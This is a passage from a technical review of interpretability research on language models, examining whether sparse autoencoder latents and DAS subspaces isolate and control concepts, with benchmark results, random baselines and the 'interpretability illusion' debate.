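Even when each of an SAE's latents tracks a different concept, editing one latent can still change several concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues measured how closely each latent tracks a single concept, then set latents in the same SAEs to new values and recorded which concepts changed in the model's last layer.

They generated 382,459 sentences from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences through weighted random choices. Each sentence has labels for four concepts:

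- voice (active or passive);
- tense (present or past);
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative);
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

They used a grammar to control how often two values occurred together. In the main experiments, they made science sentences increasingly likely to be positive, until the correlation reached 1, and trained new SAEs at each level. The concepts were uncorrelated in the 1,007 test sentences, so a latent that had learned a mixture of "scientific" and "positive" would score badly. They trained several SAE designs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with neurons, public SAEs trained on natural text, and linear probes.

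### How well latents track concepts

The main measure was the mean correlation coefficient. For each value, such as "past tense", one finds the latent whose activation correlates best with it on the training sentences, then measures that correlation on the test sentences. The score is the average of these test correlations across all values. A score of 1 means that every value has a latent whose activation correlates perfectly with it.

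Probes scored well above the SAEs until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for. Probes and one of the SAE designs kept their scores up to a correlation of about 0.5 and scored lower above that. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of hidden vectors, kept their scores even at a correlation of 1.

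To find out why the SAEs fell short, Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the concepts from the whole code and used four further measures:

- Informativeness is how accurately a classifier can predict the concepts.
- Explicitness is high if a very simple classifier is enough.
- Disentanglement is high if each latent helps to predict only one concept.
- Completeness is high if each concept depends on only one latent.

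A latent's disentanglement is 1 + Σ *pⱼ* log *pⱼ*, where *pⱼ* is the share of its usefulness that goes to predicting concept *j* and the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. With four concepts, a latent scores 1 if it helps to predict only tense, 0.5 if it is equally useful for tense and voice, and 0 if it is equally useful for all four. Completeness applies the same formula to the latents' shares in predicting one concept.

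All the SAE designs scored high on every measure except completeness. Most latents tracked one concept, but each concept was split over many latents. With most designs, a probe needed about ten latents before its performance levelled off, and with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a single latent might fail to change its own concept but would rarely change the others.

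### Steering one concept and measuring the rest

Steering means setting a feature to a chosen value instead of copying its value from another input. For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues took the latent that correlated best with it and set that latent to five times its highest value in the training data. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error and ran the remaining layers. They then used probes on the final layer to estimate the change in the log-odds of all 11 concept values.

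Let Δ(*i* → *j*) be the size of the change in value *j* after steering the latent for value *i*. Then

Selectivity of *i* = Δ(*i* → *i*) / Σ Δ(*i* → *j*)

Independence of *i* = Δ(*i* → *i*) / Σ Δ(*j* → *i*)

where the sums cover every value *j* of the other concepts. A "past tense" latent is selective if steering it changes little besides tense. Past tense is independent if steering the latents for other concepts barely affects it.

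Both scores can exceed 1. A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects together are as large as the intended effect. Eight values lie outside sentiment, so a sentiment latent that changed every value equally would have a selectivity of 1/8, or 0.125. The table gives average scores, with the best individual score in brackets.

| SAE design, correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
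| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK, 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK, 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift, 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift, 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

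A selectivity of 0.3 with eight other values means that each of those values changed, on average, about 40% as much as the target. This is much more than one would expect from the high disentanglement scores. Correlated training data did not consistently lower selectivity, since TopK SAEs for Gemma scored higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1.

The ReLU rows are weak evidence about SAEs in general, because those SAEs were hardly sparse. Between 40% and 50% of their latents were active on a typical input, compared with under 3% for the TopK SAEs. But TopK latents also had side effects, which on average added up to more than the intended effect.

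A low ratio could also mean that steering had little effect on the target, which is plausible when one latent carries only part of a concept. Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with latents chosen by gradient attribution, which favours those with a strong effect on the target. The effects became much larger, but selectivity fell slightly, so a weak effect on the target doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low ratio.

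The strength of the intervention is a more serious concern. Mueller and colleagues report selectivity only when the latents are set to five times their maximum, higher than any input had driven them. The probes were accurate on ordinary sentences, but they may be unreliable on hidden vectors this unusual. They are also only a proxy for the model's behaviour. A few samples of generated text suggest that steering did change what the model wrote. With the science latent steered, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a girl who had a congenital heart defect.

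Mueller and colleagues also steered only with SAEs, so the spillover could come from the latents or from the models themselves. The study has no equivalent of the DAS result in GPT-2 small, which showed that country and continent could be changed separately in that model. Gemma was trained on natural text, where domain and sentiment are probably related, and its later layers may compute one from the other. The test also covers only four categorical concepts, in sentences from a single grammar.

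### Effects that add up and still spill over

Mueller and colleagues tested whether the side effects come from latents interfering with one another. They steered two latents separately, added up their effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. They did this for positive sentiment and the science domain at five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times each latent's maximum. The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case.

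This is compatible with low selectivity. Suppose a latent for positive sentiment and a latent for science have directions of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.4, and the later layers read each concept by projecting the hidden vector onto its direction. Steering by 5 then gives:

| Latents steered | Change in positive sentiment | Change in science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | +5 | +2 |
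| Science | +2 | +5 |
| Both | +7 | +7 |

The effects add up exactly, yet each latent changes both concepts. If the sentiment latent had the same overlap with eight other values, its selectivity would be 5/(8 × 2) = 0.31, about what the ReLU SAEs scored. Effects add in any linear system, however much its directions overlap. Additive effects are therefore not evidence that two latents occupy separate subspaces, although Mueller and colleagues describe them that way. Additivity was almost guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders, because they were trained on the final layer, where the probes were also applied. The other designs were in the middle of the network, so their additivity is an empirical finding about the layers between them and the probes.

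Additivity could be useful, because a researcher who knows the side effects can cancel them. In the example, raising the sentiment latent by 5.95 and lowering the science latent by 2.38 changes sentiment by 5 and science by 0. But the researcher needs labels for every concept that should stay the same, and the side effects must be similar across inputs.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

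One explanation for the gap between tracking a concept and controlling it is that different latents do the two jobs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, start by listing the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours when the model's output matrix is applied to it. They then give the latent two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on its list.
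- The output score measures how probable and how highly ranked the best-placed token on the list becomes when they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 is active on the word "primary" and favours the same word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering it weakly has no effect, and steering it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produces a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

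Arad and colleagues gave input and output scores to 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Few latents scored high on both. High input scores were mostly in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, while latents in between tended to score low on both. The SAEs that Mueller and colleagues steered in Gemma were at layer 13 of 26, except for the sparse shift autoencoders, which were at the final layer. Few latents at layer 13 are likely to control the output directly.

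Choosing latents by output score improves steering, though by less than the paper's main claim of two to three times. That figure is relative to scores published earlier for AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. In Arad and colleagues' own runs on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so discarding latents with low output scores also discards the concepts that were hardest to steer. This makes the comparison with other methods favor SAEs.

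The gap also occurs with methods other than SAEs. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) steered with the difference between average hidden vectors for two groups of prompts, and found concepts that were present in the model but not aligned with its output, so steering had no effect. Using a single latent for a concept that is split over many may also contribute to the gap. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering, and suggests adding split latents whose directions are similar to a probe's.

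However, none of this explains why latents that do control the output also change other concepts. The output score only measures whether a latent promotes its own tokens. Gradient attribution also selects latents by their effect, but it did not make steering more selective.

### How one latent's effect varies between inputs

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) distinguishes two problems with steering. An effect may change direction between contexts, and it may spread to other latents. Averages like those in the selectivity scores can hide the first problem. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues studied this problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) by removing the same latent in many contexts.

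Removing a latent always changes the hidden vector along the same direction, but later layers can turn that change into different effects on the output. Hoang and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent, and recorded how the score of every next token changed. They repeated this for up to 64 contexts per latent and compared the directions of the changes. If their average cosine similarity is close to 1, the latent's effect varies across contexts almost only in strength. If not, the changes may still lie within a few dimensions, or they may be diffuse, with no simple pattern.

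They expected latents for fixed facts to have stable effects. For these, they used the latents that SAEBench's trained mask selects for a city's country in RAVEL. The table covers the latents with at least eight usable contexts.

| SAE design | Country latents tested | Same direction in every context | Effects within a few dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36% |
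| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30% |

Most of the other latents had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns. A latent for "France" might raise the probability of rival countries in one sentence and affect the probability of a language in another, so the effect of setting it to a fixed value would depend on the sentence.

These counts probably make the latents for countries look less consistent than they are. The mask selected 12,900 latents from the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of its dictionary, and most of those are very unlikely to be specific to countries. The comparison also ignores the size of each effect, so latents that barely change the output count as much as latents that change it a lot. Because the comparison covers the whole vocabulary, small changes to thousands of other tokens could hide a consistent effect on country names.

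Hoang and colleagues also examined latents that are active whenever the model carries out an operation on the prompt, such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule. Their effects were even less stable. Of 239 such latents, only three had effects along a single direction, and three more had effects within a few dimensions. This makes sense, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require different changes to the output. The model still depended on these latents. In a task where the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, removing nine TopK latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, whereas removing nine other latents that were similarly active left it at 94% on average.

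Such variation is compatible with the additivity that Mueller and colleagues found, because two effects can add up on every sentence even if the size of each effect differs between sentences. But the variation makes side effects harder to cancel, because a correction calculated on one set of sentences may be wrong for another.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

In the example with sentiment and science, the spillover came from the overlap between two directions, so making the directions perpendicular would remove it. A long dictionary can't do this completely. Gemma-2 2B's hidden vectors have 2,304 dimensions. If an SAE has 65,536 directions of length one, a result called the Welch bound implies that

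average over latents of Σ (cosine similarity with each other latent)² ≥ 65,536/2,304 − 1 ≈ 27

This corresponds to a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02, but each latent overlaps with 65,535 others. If later layers read every concept by projection, the squared side effects would total about 27 times the squared intended effect. Networks can avoid much of these side effects by filtering out small values, as ReLU did in the example with France, Japan and Kenya.

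In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tested whether reducing the overlap helps. They trained a TopK SAE for Gemma-2 2B with a penalty on similar directions, then fine-tuned the model on mathematics with the SAE in place. They found 12 latents for men's first names and swapped them in 30 word problems, giving 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in the solution 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems hardly changed.

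The improvement is clear, but a quarter of the exchanges still failed. The rest of the text matched the original solution only slightly better with the strongest penalty than with no penalty, and the two weaker penalties made the match worse. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the test is fairly easy to pass in one respect, because a person's name has no bearing on the arithmetic. They also retrained the model around the SAE, so the result shows that a model can learn to use more separable directions, but not that an ordinary model already has them.

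A latent's effect can depend heavily on context. In one example, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one that is active on text about aquariums. The model still solved the problem correctly, but it named Aquaman as the writer of the letters.

Perpendicular directions can still have overlapping effects. If *x* and *y* are perpendicular and a later layer computes sentiment as *x* + 0.5*y*, steering *y* changes sentiment. This may be one reason penalising similar directions reduced absorption in C²R without improving its RAVEL score.

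### Suppressing a latent instead of amplifying it

SAE latents look better in experiments that change them less drastically. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tried to remove one concept, such as a news topic, while leaving the others intact. They compared SAE latents with neurons in two language models, using five datasets.

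Their method accounts for latents that respond to several concepts at different strengths. It multiplies an activation by 1 − π, where π is the probability, given the activation's size, that it came from the target concept. Activations outside the target concept's usual range are left unchanged. Suppose the target concept is sports news, and a value of 4 is three times as common there as in all other topics combined, with every topic weighted equally. Then π is 0.75, and the method reduces the activation to 1.

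Fereidouni and colleagues measured precision as the loss of accuracy on the target concept minus the average loss on the others. When they partially suppressed the selected latents or neurons, SAE latents were more precise than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set them to zero instead, SAE latents were more precise in only 19 of 40. The advantage of SAEs therefore depended on the intervention, and some of the spillover that Mueller and colleagues measured may likewise come from pushing latents far beyond their normal range. A direct test would measure selectivity again at ordinary activation levels, with a supervised subspace for comparison.

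## Whether a high score shows that a concept was found

Training produces the masks and subspaces behind these scores. Given enough freedom, it can find a swap that changes the answers it should, even if the network doesn't normally use the swapped feature or an SAE's latents don't correspond to concepts. To learn how easily this happens, researchers have run the same procedures on SAEs with random parts, on a part of a network that seems to play no role in the task, and on untrained networks.

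### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose SAEs missed most of the known features in realistic synthetic data, also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding some parts at or near random values:

- A frozen decoder keeps every direction in the dictionary at its random starting value, so only the encoder learns.
- A nearly frozen decoder lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.
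- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each latent responds to. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the usual benchmarks measure learned features, ordinary SAEs should do much better than these baselines. The paper's headline is that they don't. The baselines scored 0.73 against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs on causal editing, which is SAEBench's RAVEL test, and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing. However, the two figures come from different baselines. These are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12:

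| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline came close to the ordinary SAE on both tests. The one that matched it on RAVEL was 6 points behind on probing, and the one that came closest on probing was 17 points behind on RAVEL.

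Each test also depends mostly on one half of the SAE. A probe uses only the code, and training can still adapt the encoder that produces it when the decoder is frozen. The stricter baseline for probing is therefore the SAE with a frozen encoder, which scored 0.64 (guessing would score 0.50). A swap changes the hidden vector along the decoder's directions, so the stricter baseline for RAVEL is the SAE with a frozen decoder, which scored 0.55. The ordinary SAE's lead over each baseline was statistically significant. Part of its lead on RAVEL may come from better reconstruction, because SAEBench doesn't add the reconstruction error back after a swap.

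The frozen encoder still scores high enough to raise doubts about using this test to judge whether an SAE has isolated concepts. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

The results for interpretability were similar. For each of 200 latents, GPT-4o-mini read texts that strongly activated the latent, described it, and used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 with the nearly frozen decoder. Even with the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. So a latent can have a readable description even when its response is a random projection of the hidden vector.

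The comparison on RAVEL is less informative at layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored only 0.51 and 0.53, and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Ineffective swaps would score about one half, so the similarity mainly shows that neither kind of SAE separated the attributes.

### Whether a nearly frozen decoder is a fair baseline

A decoder whose directions had to stay close to random ones did as well on RAVEL as a fully trained decoder. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had moved little. They suspected that SAEs improve mainly through small adjustments to random directions, and built the baseline to test this.

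They also calculated how likely such a decoder is to represent a given concept. The probability that a random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of 73,728 other random directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the nearly frozen SAE can't have found the true features and must be combining almost random directions efficiently.

This calculation rules out a close match between a latent and a concept, but not a substantial partial one. Let *r* be a latent's starting direction and *g* the direction of a concept. In so many dimensions the two are almost perpendicular, so the direction

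*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*g*

has length one and satisfies the constraint. Its cosine similarity with the concept is 0.6, while two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A constraint of 0.8 therefore allows a good deal of learning.

Results with tighter constraints suggest that this learning matters. The second column below gives the similarity a direction could reach to a concept that is perpendicular to the direction's starting point.

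| Minimum similarity to the random start | Possible similarity to a concept | Variance explained | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The last row differs slightly from the frozen decoder in the earlier table because it uses the same kind of random start as the other rows here. Most of the fall in the RAVEL score occurs between 0.95 and 1, where the directions can no longer move at all. So a small learned change in direction, shared across many latents, seems to be enough for a good score, but random directions alone are not.

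The nearly frozen decoder is thus a poor stand-in for an SAE that has learned nothing, but it shows that an SAE can score 0.73 on RAVEL without any single latent pointing closely along a concept's direction. This matters to anyone who wants to label latents and edit them one at a time. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs, and they recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design.

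### What an audit of SAEBench found

A metric can be repeatable without measuring the right thing. Chanin tested SAEBench for both repeatability and validity by rerunning its tests on a fixed SAE, following scores during training, and comparing scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

RAVEL's disentanglement score varied far less between runs than its cause score, with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.019. This is only possible if the isolation score falls when the cause score rises. Each run trains a new mask, and the masks apparently differ in how they balance changing the target attribute against protecting the others. Two runs can therefore give the same overall score while selecting features that behave rather differently.

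It is harder to establish whether the score tracks the quality of an SAE. Chanin's synthetic data contained 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies, so researchers could measure how well an SAE had recovered them. But RAVEL can't be run on this data, because it requires a language model whose answers can change, and the synthetic vectors don't come from one. The comparison with partly random SAEs is the nearest available substitute.

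Two other SAEBench metrics also intervene on latents, but they read the effect from a probe instead of the model's own output:

- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each class in a category, such as each profession. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for instance where every doctor is male. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

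Chanin compared both metrics with how closely the directions of 35 synthetic SAEs matched the true features. The table gives the rank correlation for each metric. The TPP column covers features common enough that the SAEs should have learned them.

| Latents removed | TPP | SCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −0.03 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| 500 | 0.60 | −0.64 |

At the standard setting of 10 latents, TPP was unrelated to recovery. SCR looked better at that setting, but a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to have lower SCR scores. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, both scores at 500 latents fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

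Sparse probing did better, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts at least partly covered by the dictionary. However, its accuracy can be close to the maximum even when the dictionary is fairly inaccurate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

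### A swap through a direction the network doesn't use

DAS can also give misleading results, even with a single direction. For a swap to change the answer, the value along the direction must differ between the two inputs, and changing that value must affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can meet both conditions by combining unrelated components, one that differs between the inputs and another that affects the output.

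Their example is a network that copies a number *x*. It computes the hidden vector (*x*, 0, *x*) and then the output

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is zero for every input. Only the third carries the number to the output.

Take 1 as the base and 5 as the source, so that the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5):

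| Direction swapped | Hidden vector after the swap | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, a mix of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along the mixed direction works as well as swapping the third neuron. The source and base differ along this direction because their first neurons differ, and the swap spreads that difference over the first and second neurons. This raises the second neuron from 0 to 2, a value it never normally has, and the output rises by 4. An experimenter who saw only the outputs would conclude that the mixed direction holds *x*.

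Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the earlier task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, first inside the MLP of layer 8. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 internal activations pass through a matrix that outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the rest of the model.

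They then divided the direction into a connected part, which affects the MLP's output, and a disconnected part, which doesn't. If the model really uses the direction, swapping only the connected part should work about as well as swapping the whole direction. For comparison, they repeated the test in the residual stream after layer 8. No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so they defined the connected part as the part that lies in the 192 dimensions read by the three attention heads that copy the name.

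The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, each swap removed on average. At 100%, the two names are equally likely. The last column shows how often the model switched to the other name.

| What was swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP: all activations | −8% | 0% |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
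| MLP: disconnected part | 0% | 0% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, the DAS direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, but most of this effect depended on the disconnected part. Replacing all the activations, which should transfer at least as much information, slightly strengthened the preference. In the residual stream, the connected part of the DAS direction kept most of the effect. The residual stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the three heads' attention was most sensitive.

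Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP reads from the stream, so its activations will correlate with the signal passing between those components, and some combination of activations will be able to write the signal back.

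The MLP might instead contain two real subspaces that normally cancel each other, and the swap might disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely because such exact cancellation would have to occur in many MLPs. They recommend searching in the residual stream, through which all information at a token must pass, and checking how a direction works inside the model as well as how it affects the output.

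### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept most of these observations but reject the word "illusion". Hidden vectors vary along whatever directions the inputs produce, and these have no reason to be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. A faithful feature can therefore also have a disconnected part.

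They illustrate this with the third neuron of the copying network. Its direction (0, 0, 1) has a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that a swap with the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length one to strengthen their point, but an ordinary swap along the rescaled direction gives the vector (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The third neuron then passes the test. So does the misleading mixture, whose connected part lies along the same line, because this network has only one connected direction. The example is too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that its labels are arbitrary,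 since a rotation of the three hidden coordinates would exchange the roles of the two directions.

The objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, in a task that GPT-2 small gets right about 92% of the time, and Wu and colleagues would interpret such a score as a failure to find the variable. They add that a swap can remove a large share of the model's preference for the right name without changing its answer. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that removes half of the preference still matters.

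Makelov and colleagues also trained single directions in the MLPs of GPT2-XL to change the model's answers about facts. Many of these directions did change the answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. But they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, such a direction only needs to produce the source's answer, and would probably fail for any other fact.

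So neither experiment shows an unused direction reaching high interchange intervention accuracy on new inputs. The copying network shows that this is possible in principle, and the random matrices show that it requires little of the component. The risk is smaller for the MIB scores, because DAS searched the residual stream there.

### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

A linear featuriser like the rotation in DAS can mix the numbers in a hidden vector, but it can't calculate much from them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, asks what happens without this restriction. They prove that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network if five conditions hold:

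- The set of possible inputs is countable, like the set of all finite texts.
- No two inputs have the same hidden vector at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden vector that produces it.
- The network has enough coordinates, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place.
- The network solves the task.

A perfect match means an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% for swaps between real inputs.

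The network that adds three numbers shows roughly why this is possible. Suppose it adds the first two numbers first, but we hypothesise that it starts with the last two. For the base 1, 3, 5 and the source 4, 5, 6, swapping the sum of the last two should give 1 + 11 = 12. Because each input has its own hidden vector, a flexible featuriser can work like a lookup table and assign 8 to the base and 11 to the source, even if the network never computes either sum. After the swap, the inverse only has to return any hidden vector from which the later layers produce 12. The swap can therefore succeed because the featuriser does the calculation that we wanted to find in the network.

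Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions realistic. They show, for example, that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different hidden vectors, if we ignore rounding. But the theorem only guarantees that a suitable featuriser exists. Training might not find one, or the featuriser it finds might fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore also tested reversible neural networks as non-linear featurisers, scoring them on held-out data.

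One experiment used the task of deciding whether (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*), on which DAS was first tested. With linear maps, accuracy for the two equalities fell in the third layer of a small network, which suggests that the variables are no longer available there in a simple form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it could no longer be used to locate the variables. The most flexible map still exceeded 80% accuracy in a network with random weights, which can't do the task.

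The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, again with the order of the names as the variable. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in untrained models of every size. They also matched the algorithm, though less perfectly, to the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

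The "any algorithm" result is weaker in practice than in theory. When the hypothesis was that the small network copies *w* to a separate variable, accuracy stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small, since *w* did seem to be encoded in the hidden vectors.

Linear maps distinguished trained from untrained models much better. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout, including before training. This supports using linear DAS, but it doesn't prove that networks represent their variables linearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers may miss real variables if they insist on linearity, but have no principled limit on how flexible a map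 may be if they don't.

This problem also arises outside neural featurisers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when two causal models agree exactly under matched interventions, this agreement doesn't determine where the detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one. Locating the variables requires an explicit alignment that assigns a separate part of the detailed model to each.

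### Non-linear versions of DAS in the 2025 competition

The question became practical in the competition based on MIB. Besides the version of DAS with tanh, the same team entered one that, according to Arad and colleagues, also adds a small neural network that mixes the features during training. For Llama-3.1, the accuracies averaged over layers were as follows, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
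| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 75% (83%) | 58% (64%) | 63% (70%) |
| DAS with tanh | 84% (89%) | 70% (79%) | 72% (79%) |
| DAS with a small network and tanh | 83% (89%) | 70% (78%) | 72% (79%) |

The average score for country, which had been the hardest of the three attributes, rose by 12 points. Either the new featurisers captured country information that a linear subspace misses, or they computed part of the answer themselves. Arad and colleagues raise the second possibility, citing the results on untrained models, and call for more controls.

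Some details make it less likely that the featurisers computed the country. Adding the small network brought no improvement over tanh alone, although it can compute much more. The tanh version also failed to improve on DAS for the carried digit, which is a simple function of the input. Moreover, Arad and colleagues state that the small network is active only during training. If the final swap used just the learned rotation, the feature was linear after all, and the improvement would mean that ordinary DAS had settled on a poor subspace. All of this is indirect evidence, however, and several controls would be more decisive:

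- **An untrained model.** Train the same featuriser on a copy of Llama-3.1 with random weights. If the score remains high, the featuriser is supplying the answers.
- **False labels.** Assign countries to cities at random, so that swapping in Tokyo should produce "Kenya". The model has no such variable, so a high score would show that the featuriser can memorise the assignment.
- **New values.** Test the featuriser on cities in countries that its training data did not include. A lookup table can't contain these countries. The held-out sentences in the Pythia experiments were an easier test, because the variable had only two values and both occurred in training.
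- **Different sizes.** Report accuracy for featurisers of increasing flexibility, on both the trained and the untrained model. In the Pythia experiments, maps with one or two layers eventually reached perfect accuracy as training progressed, while the eight-layer map needed no training of the model at all. A gain that a very simple map achieves only in the trained model is better evidence of a real variable.
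- **The normal pathway.** Identify which earlier components write the feature and which later ones read it when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the residual stream and found that the attention heads already known to signal the order of the names write to it.

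## Finding unlabelled concepts and adding partial supervision

All of these controls apply to a variable that somebody has already named. Researchers can't use DAS to discover a new concept, because they need a concept in mind to write its training pairs. With an SAE, they can read the texts that activate each latent and may find a concept they would not have thought to test.

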